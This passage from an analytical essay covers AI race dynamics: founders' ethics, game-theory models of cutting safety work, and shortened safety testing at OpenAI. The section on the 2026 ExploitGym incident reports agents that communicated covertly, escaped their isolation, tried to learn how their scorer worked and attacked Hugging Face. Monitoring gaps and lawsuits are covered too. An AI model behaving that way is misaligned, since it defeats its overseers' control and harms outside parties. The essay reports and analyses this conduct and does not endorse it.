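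Founders can also affect when AGI arrives, even if they can't prevent it. Venkatesh (2023) makes a similar point about fossil fuels in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*. If people are going to burn the whole supply anyway, one person's restraint may not reduce total emissions, but slowing them may still reduce the harm. A few extra years before AGI would be valuable in the same way if researchers used them to make it safer.

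Some people set these calculations aside and say that building AGI is wrong because it makes the builder complicit in a reckless race. Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, shows that a simple appeal to complicity would also forbid almost all shopping, since almost everything we buy depends on oil companies that violate people's rights. He proposes asking how essential the harm is to the act. By that standard, developing AGI looks better than developing chemical weapons, which exist to hurt people. The difference shrinks if, as some critics believe, nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence without a large risk of catastrophe.

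Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, also thinks that the wrongness of taking part cannot be the whole answer. She thinks we first need to explain how one person's act matters to the result, and that other moral reasons can build on that. This is easier to explain for AI companies than for shoppers, because there are few AI companies and each one's decisions can change what the others do.

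### Who decides which builder is better?

Every company in the race can sincerely believe that it is a better builder than its rivals. OpenAI's founders believed they would be better than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to try their own approach. These companies can't all be right, although nearly all of them could be better than the worst competitor. That weaker claim justifies entry only if the newcomer's chance of winning comes from reducing the worst competitor's chance rather than a better company's.

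Suppose company B enters the race after company A and takes ten percentage points of A's chance of coming first. B considers itself careful and A careless, so it assigns itself the earlier risk of 15% and A the risk of 30%, and calculates that its entry lowered the total risk by 1.5 points. A believes the opposite and calculates that B raised it by 1.5 points. If they are equally careful, B's entry only makes everyone hurry more.

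The philosophy blog post *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) describes an "each/we dilemma", in which each person acts rightly by their own moral theory but together they produce a result they all abhor. The AI race could be such a dilemma even if every founder reasons well. It is more likely to be one if founders misjudge themselves, because those who overestimate their own carefulness are the most likely to conclude that the world needs their company. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* notes that we mostly hear this excuse from people who stand to gain by the act or lose by refusing, and suggests that self-interest and wishful thinking may be behind it. This is a good reason to want someone else to check a founder's reasoning, though it doesn't prove that the founder is wrong.

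In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) makes this objection to Amodei in particular. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. He writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argues that all of Amodei's proposals for slowing down would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them if they got in its way.

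Karpf is equally sceptical of evaluators who work inside the company. Banks accept resident supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that legal backing either to leave for jobs in the industry or to be outmatched by it.

A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be good, and Karpf himself calls the proposals potentially good ideas. His complaint that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself has also been weaker since November, when Amodei proposed binding legislation and said states should be free to go further. But Karpf's objection still applies to the decision to build. Amodei has promised to stop if safe AI looks impossible, but Anthropic would make that judgement itself, and the people who would bear most of the risk have no say in whether Anthropic is the better builder.

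### The case for joining anyway

Some people who chose to work at Anthropic accept much of this criticism. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at a grant-making organisation, where his work included studying AI risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explains why he left to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

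Carlsmith would prefer that nobody develop superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely, and he has since written more about this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. As long as companies are building it anyway, he thinks he may do more good by working inside one of them. This is consistent, because someone can think a race should not exist and still try to make one of the competitors safer. But Anthropic has more to prove than he does, because it has to show that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race, while he only has to show that Anthropic is safer with him than with whoever would have had his job.

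Carlsmith also thinks that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it makes public. In the comments on his post, a reader asked why he would accept shares in the company when he might have to judge whether its models were safe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Leaving the race could cost employees who own shares a great deal of money, and the company's leaders have the most shares as well as the most influence. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for himself and his family, and to keep reconsidering.

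Another Anthropic employee replied that owning shares affected his thinking far less than his social surroundings and his stable, high-status job did. MacAskill had similarly warned that people who take a lucrative job for good reasons may gradually adopt their colleagues' values. He suggested that they declare their intentions publicly, so that changing their minds would be embarrassing. An employee can do this fairly easily by promising to give money away, but it is harder to specify in advance exactly when a company should abandon the race.

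A reader of Carlsmith's post quoted an answer to this question by Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself. Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he wasn't sure what it wanted, his decision would depend on what stopping would achieve, since other companies and governments might treat it as a serious warning or might dismiss it and carry on.

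Karnofsky applies the counterfactual test to leaving the race, just as founders apply it to joining. The test sets no upper limit on risk. In the worked example, it favoured entry because the risk was 24% with entry and 25.5% without. It would favour entry just as strongly if those figures were 64% and 65.5%. A company that relies only on this test can therefore keep building at any level of risk, as long as it believes leaving would make things worse.

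## When does a racer gain by cutting safety work?

A company that has decided to join the race must still choose how careful to be. In the worked example of a newcomer, careful and careless builders had fixed levels of risk, but a builder can drop precautions when it sees a rival catching up. Game theorists have modeled this choice by having each racer set its precautions knowing that its rivals are doing the same.

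*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known of these models. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that this AI works safely is the winning team's *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster.

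A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds that last outcome. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

### How much safety can a leader afford?

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing less than *s* − *D*. Undercutting the leader in this way gives the laggard a payoff of almost *s* − *D*, the chance that its own AI is safe. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by what that outcome is worth to the laggard. It therefore undercuts whenever

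*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or more simply *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader stays ahead only if its safety is no higher than *D*/*e*, and it has no reason to go lower. The paper's result is therefore that the leader chooses *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The laggard could then win by setting its safety just under 0.2, which would be worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same amount, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the laggard gains nothing by cutting safety to win.

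A lead of 1 equals all the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If a full set of precautions took ten months, *D* = 0.2 would be a two-month lead. To be completely safe, the leader would need to be ten months ahead at *e* = 1 and five months ahead at *e* = 0.5. Two equal teams take no precautions unless neither minds losing.

This gives some support to people who want a responsible company to be well ahead, because it can use its lead to do safety work. But a newcomer that cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 90% at *e* = 1, even if the newcomer never wins. A careful company that joins the race and comes a close second may therefore make the winner less careful.

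### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. In this model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, capability matters more than cutting corners.

If one of *n* equally cautious teams cuts its safety *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But its AI is now more dangerous in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The team gains by cutting as long as *se*/*µ* is greater than 1/*n*, so teams keep cutting until safety falls to *µ*/(*en*), or stay fully safe if that value is above 1. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it loses less by cutting safety.

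With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team then cannot tell whether cutting safety work would decide who wins. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety work when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When teams know everyone's capability, even a very strong team cuts safety work if another strong team is close behind.

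More teams usually mean more danger. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the risk by making a weak winner less likely. This exception is little comfort, because at *e* = 0.5, five teams become safer than two only once the risk is already down to about 5%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. In this newer model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and spending on speed rises with the number of firms. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. If this is right, a company's decision to race is not evidence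 that it expects AGI to be good, even for itself.

Their model also implies a reason not to cut safety work. If one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its rivals should slow down too. They won't slow down in response if they expect the firm to break its promise.

### Where a short timeline matters

The results of *Racing to the Precipice* do not depend on how far away AI is. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) added the length of the race in *To regulate or not*. In their model, developers must complete a number of steps to reach a large final prize, and they earn a small reward at each step. Unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but they may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. In the simulation, developers copy whoever is doing better.

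In the paper's main example, the final prize is worth 10,000 and each step pays 4. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, or 25 times the ordinary reward, so being first matters most. If it takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and developers do better to protect their steady income. When developers who were always unsafe faced a 60% risk of disaster, they took over in short races, while safe developers took over in long ones.

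Suppose that in a short race unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If everyone is unsafe, they reach the prize 1.5 times as quickly but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of disaster. They would all be better off safe if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means a risk above 33%. But a single unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize, so safe behaviour takes over only when the risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers cut safety work and are all worse off for it. The range widens with more developers, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

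Han and colleagues included developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. This kind of retaliation often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it didn't change the thresholds in short races.

The argument for haste is therefore right that each racer loses more by being cautious when the finish line is near. But between 33% and 78%, all the racers would gain from a rule against cutting safety, so it doesn't follow that they should be allowed to cut it. The result also depends on a huge final prize, which AGI may not offer if the advantage it gives doesn't last.

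Han and colleagues find that when the risk of disaster is below 33%, unsafe development is best for the developers as a group, and in some long races they would even encourage risk-taking. This doesn't count the effects on everybody else, for whom a 30% chance of disaster might be terrible even if it is a good bet for the developers.

### When does a laggard gamble?

Unlike these models, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) allows a racer to wait. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, and in each period they can deploy what they have or hold off until they understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

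A laggard gambles if it badly wants its rival not to win and its cruder technology has a decent chance of working. Otherwise it waits. A state that is hopelessly behind is therefore less dangerous than one that is moderately behind, and a frustrated laggard may become more careful if it catches up. The leader may also take more risks, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues found that a tie was the worst case, but in this model a tie can be safer than a gap because the racers have different options. In the earlier model, any small cut in safety breaks a tie, so each team has a strong incentive to drop its precautions. In this model, evenly matched teams can deploy a less powerful version that they understand well, or wait for a safer one. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a few weeks' advantage would decide the outcome.

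Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if doing so carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, the laggard waits and the leader holds back too. Research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead cautious states to deploy. Further safety improvements would then reduce the overall danger, and in this model reducing enmity never increases it.

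### How luck changes the incentive

A small advantage counts for less if research depends on luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the Armstrong model to two states, where both performance (capability minus safety) and luck affect who wins. Its "decisiveness" parameter, *m*, measures how reliably better performance wins. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and almost always at *m* = 30.

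States cut safety less when luck matters more, because cutting is less likely to change who wins. Luck also weakens the finding that information is dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities can reveal a close race, which encourages cutting, or a wide gap, which discourages it. In the paper's illustration, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m*, which rises as luck matters less, is above about 6. The original finding returns as the role of luck approaches zero.

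A short timeline could also encourage haste in another way. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American project soon put speed first. This fits the suggestion, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

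The modeled race becomes even more dangerous if the loser's precautions also matter, as they would if every competitor ran risky tests along the way. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so both states are less careful.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the payoffs below to represent the view of those who favour racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of each player's payoffs matters.

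| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so they both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A promise from B to hold back doesn't change this, because A would race even if it believed the promise.

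In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Reducing the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 is enough to produce one:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now holds back if it expects B to hold back, and races if it expects B to race. The same is true for any payoff below 3 for racing alone. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2 whatever B does, so A does better by holding back only if *q* is above two-thirds. If racing alone were worth only 1, the threshold would fall to one-half.

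*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because winning it would endanger the winner too. If so, evidence that a rival is holding back can be enough to stop a state from racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs must also change, for example through a penalty for racing or a reward for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a reward, in which a leader shares other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology.

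### What people do in simulated races

Han later helped test a race like the one in his model on real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Players also earned up to 2.4 points a round, always more for an unsafe choice than for a safe one.

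A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose all their earnings. The chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if all their choices had been unsafe, and proportionally lower if only some had been. From the second round on, players made unsafe choices 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. At that rate, a winner in the 90% group had about an even chance of losing everything.

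The researchers had predicted that people would act more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group took more risks, but that comparison is less reliable because the researchers added the group later and recruited a much larger share of its participants from South Africa.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. It was clearest when both players had just chosen safe, and even then it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers had not planned either of these tests in advance.

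Still, the players tended to follow their rival even though the unsafe choice always had the higher short-term payoff. They behaved more like people in a trust dilemma than like people who would cut corners whatever their rival did. AI companies may behave differently, partly because the players' disasters hurt nobody else.

War games have more realistic roles but produce weaker data. In *Intelligence Rising*, players represent the American and Chinese governments and AI companies competing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. An independent interviewer questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

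The facilitators recalled that the companies generally ended up racing, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Races tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which fits poorly with models that have a single winner.

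These are the impressions of people who ran the game and didn't report how often each thing happened. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks. Its rules start the players in something close to a race, so it shows how players behave in a race but not whether real governments and companies would enter one.

### What the models leave out

In the models, safety work puts a racer at a disadvantage, but some of it also makes a product better. A reader commenting on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the Armstrong model on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world. For example, a company would struggle to sell an agent that ignores its instructions.

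The earlier result changes if safety work also improves the product and so slows a team by only half as much. A team can then do twice as much of it with the same lead. With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. If safety work slows the team by only a fifth as much, the leader can be completely safe without falling behind. A racer therefore has little to gain by dropping safety work that customers notice, and is more tempted to drop work that only causes delay, such as waiting for outside evaluators or searching for a rare failure that no customer has seen.

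Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team can make its AI completely safe if it accepts the delay, and that it knows exactly how much risk it takes by cutting safety work. Real developers don't know whether complete safety is achievable or how much risk they are taking. If nobody has worked out how to control superintelligence, even a very large lead may not be enough to make it safe. A developer that underestimates the danger will cut more safety work than its own interests justify, and may not discover the mistake until the AI is running.

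## Has the race shortened safety testing?

In the early years of the race, OpenAI, the company whose record reporters have covered most closely, sharply cut the time it spent testing models before release. It tested GPT-4 for more than six months, ending in 2023, and GPT-4o for about a week in 2024. In 2025, some testers had only days with a new model. This is consistent with models of racing in which competitors drop precautions as their rivals catch up. But shorter tests aren't always worse, and a company can hurry for reasons other than competition. A different problem appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company while OpenAI was still testing them.

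### What testers do

Evaluators first measure what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into computer systems. They often switch off its safeguards for this, since a model that refuses to help would look weaker than it is. The company uses the results to decide what protection the model needs. Red-teamers then attack the model to find ways around that protection. Other researchers look for misalignment by giving the model chances to cheat or deceive. If they find a serious problem, the developers change the model and the testers have to repeat some of their work.

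More computing power can speed up part of safety testing. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but they can do those runs at the same time. It is harder to speed up the work of people who think of failures to look for and decide whether an odd result is a glitch or a warning. Testers may also need weeks of trying different tools and instructions to find out the most a model can do.

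### Testing times up to 2025

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out the following March. OpenAI said it had spent more than six months making the model safer. A tester later told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

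The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to test o3, OpenAI's next major model. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. The newspaper also found that OpenAI had run some tests on earlier versions of a model rather than on the version it released. OpenAI said those versions were basically identical to the final one.

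Critics of other companies complained about missing safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental and said it had already done the safety testing. Musk's xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

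A late report prevents outsiders from checking a company's tests before the public starts using the model, but it doesn't prove that the company skipped them. The fall in testing time from six months to one week also exaggerates the change at OpenAI. GPT-4 was a bigger step than most later releases, and a company that releases an improved model every few months can reuse many of its tests and results. Testing time would probably have fallen somewhat even without rivals.

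### The evaluation that became an attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

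The agents already knew how to produce the hidden answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had found the answers in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published by the company, dates the first to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report describes another on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

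A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained control of the service, so they took it offline. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the hacking evaluations on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

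OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags bad behaviour, but was not running it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what had happened.

The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so OpenAI was not rushing a product through its tests. It ran dangerous tests without using protection it already had, and restarted them two days after finding a serious breach. Haste may explain this, or the people in charge may not have understood what they were seeing. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know of the message board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication.

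METR could not determine which explanation is right, because OpenAI's own investigation and most of the earlier warning signs were outside its remit. Its three-person team spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates the team could examine and could remove confidential information from its report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. METR says that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

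### Warnings from employees

On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which republished the opening of the story. The Times had seen the messages, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees.

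This is the most direct evidence that a release schedule affected how carefully OpenAI tested its models. It does not prove that the schedule caused the July attack. The emails came months before those evaluations, and OpenAI was not preparing the main model involved for release, though it was testing that model alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for staff to raise concerns. He also accepted that the company needed to improve its safety work faster and said it had slowed some research (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*).

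### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

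The lawyers also write that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was, and California says OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information. A single set of ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, so 80 incidents could be a tiny share of all runs and still include several near-disasters.

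These are allegations, and California's account of how OpenAI learned of its loss of control differs from the company's. The California Department of Justice writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI has publicly said that its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July and that it then told Hugging Face. However, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer.

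California objects that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards while experimenting with its models. OpenAI has a good answer to part of this, because a filter that blocks hacking would make it impossible to measure how well a model can hack. But measuring this doesn't require OpenAI to stop monitoring the model, and monitoring was one of the things missing in July.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Pusateri as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests. These disclosures make it less likely that OpenAI's culture is the whole explanation, but they do not rebut the charge of haste, because all four companies are in the same race.

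Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, alleging, according to Barmann, that the company released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

### What companies offer in place of longer tests

Companies defend shorter tests partly by pointing to automation, as OpenAI did in 2025. Automated tests can cover far more cases than people can, and a company can repeat them on every new version. But they mostly find failures that somebody has already thought of, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have planned for hundreds of agents organising themselves through a service for installing software.

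Another defence is staged release, in which a company gives a model to a few users first, or starts with a weaker version, and learns from what happens. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it released in steps over nine months. Its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, later accused the company of "rewriting history" about that release. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought OpenAI's newer account of its approach favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company could follow that policy and still stage its releases, but testers with a few days are much less likely to find such evidence than testers with six months.

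Staged release also does not address the danger from models inside the company. For that, OpenAI now relies more on continuous monitoring. Since the attack, it has required that software monitor the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). If a severe alert goes off, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, a responder who got a severe alert like the one on 27 June would have needed to show that it was false to let the run continue.

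These measures have slowed OpenAI somewhat. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and at the end of August it said its largest planned training run was still on hold. Eight days later, it released GPT-6 Astra. 杨 reports that by the end of September OpenAI had also suspended the release of GPT-6.1.

Outside evaluators are also gaining access, but mostly through voluntary promises. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

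### Would more time have helped?

The clearest sign that a safety test was too short would be a danger it missed that a longer test would have caught. GPT-4o may be an example. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that a later analysis had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's report on the model, published three months after its release, rated its persuasion risk as medium, low enough for release under the company's rules. Given that rating, a longer test would have produced a more reliable result but would not have changed the decision to release the model.

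In other cases the testers noticed the problem in time and the company went ahead anyway. Another month of testing is little use if nobody with the power to stop a project acts on the results. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter its users. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to positive results from other tests and from trials with users. The July attack followed a similar pattern, with warning signs from late May onwards.

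METR's investigation shows what extra time can add. Its researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They kept seeing the name "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages and assumed it was a stage in a joint project. They didn't learn until their third visit that it usually referred to one agent that had been directing hundreds of others. By then OpenAI had also given them more complete records, so better access may have helped as much as the additional days.

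METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of their agents' misbehaviour and to allow deeper investigation of the worst cases, ideally by outsiders, as The Decoder reported after the attack. These logs would be more useful if companies also recorded how long they tested each model, which version they tested and which problems were unresolved at release. Researchers could then check whether models that were tested for less time misbehave more after release.

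### Was competition the cause?

The case that competition with a rival shortened safety testing is strongest for GPT-4o. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to go before Google. They stood to gain publicity. A two-week delay would have put the launch after the conference, but it's hard to see how it could have decided who builds AGI.

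GPT-4's long testing period also fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a developer with a large lead can take more safety precautions. No competitor had released anything comparable when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. But this is weak evidence for the model, because it is one company's behaviour on one occasion, and OpenAI also used those months to make GPT-4 more useful.

The late reports from Google and xAI are harder to explain by the race. Writing up tests takes some work, but a company can do it after the launch without delaying anything. Both companies may have cared less about publishing the reports than about releasing their models.

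In OpenAI's case in 2026, the executives' emails point to a deadline but don't show who or what set it. Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security blamed competition, saying OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a lab that had grown very fast for four years and cared more about beating rivals than strengthening its own systems, 杨 reports. Investors and customers can impose deadlines too. Altman seems to see some danger in such pressure, because he said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu.

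Some of OpenAI's weaknesses predate the current race. Five people told reporters that staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI had rivals then too, but far fewer people were trying to overtake it. A company with careless habits might have kept them even without competition, though competition makes it harder to stop and fix them.

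Amodei thinks commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" on safety, and he gave the July attack as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. He was writing about the industry as a whole. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular test was short because of a rival. Companies have been more open about the influence of competitors in their safety frameworks, the published policies on which safeguards they will have at each level of capability. Some have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them.

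## Why do companies tie safety promises to their rivals' conduct?

A safety framework consists largely of if-then promises. The company names a dangerous capability in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards it will need once a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready in time, the company is supposed to wait. A competitor clause lets the company relax a safeguard or skip the wait if a rival goes ahead without such a safeguard. These clauses are mostly about careless rivals, unlike the promise OpenAI made in its Charter to stop competing with a careful one.

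Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. By then Anthropic had moved its exception for cases where rivals are careless from a footnote about emergencies to the centre of the policy.

### From the 2023 pledge to version 3.0

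Anthropic's original policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It detailed ASL-3, which was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined, but it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the required level (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

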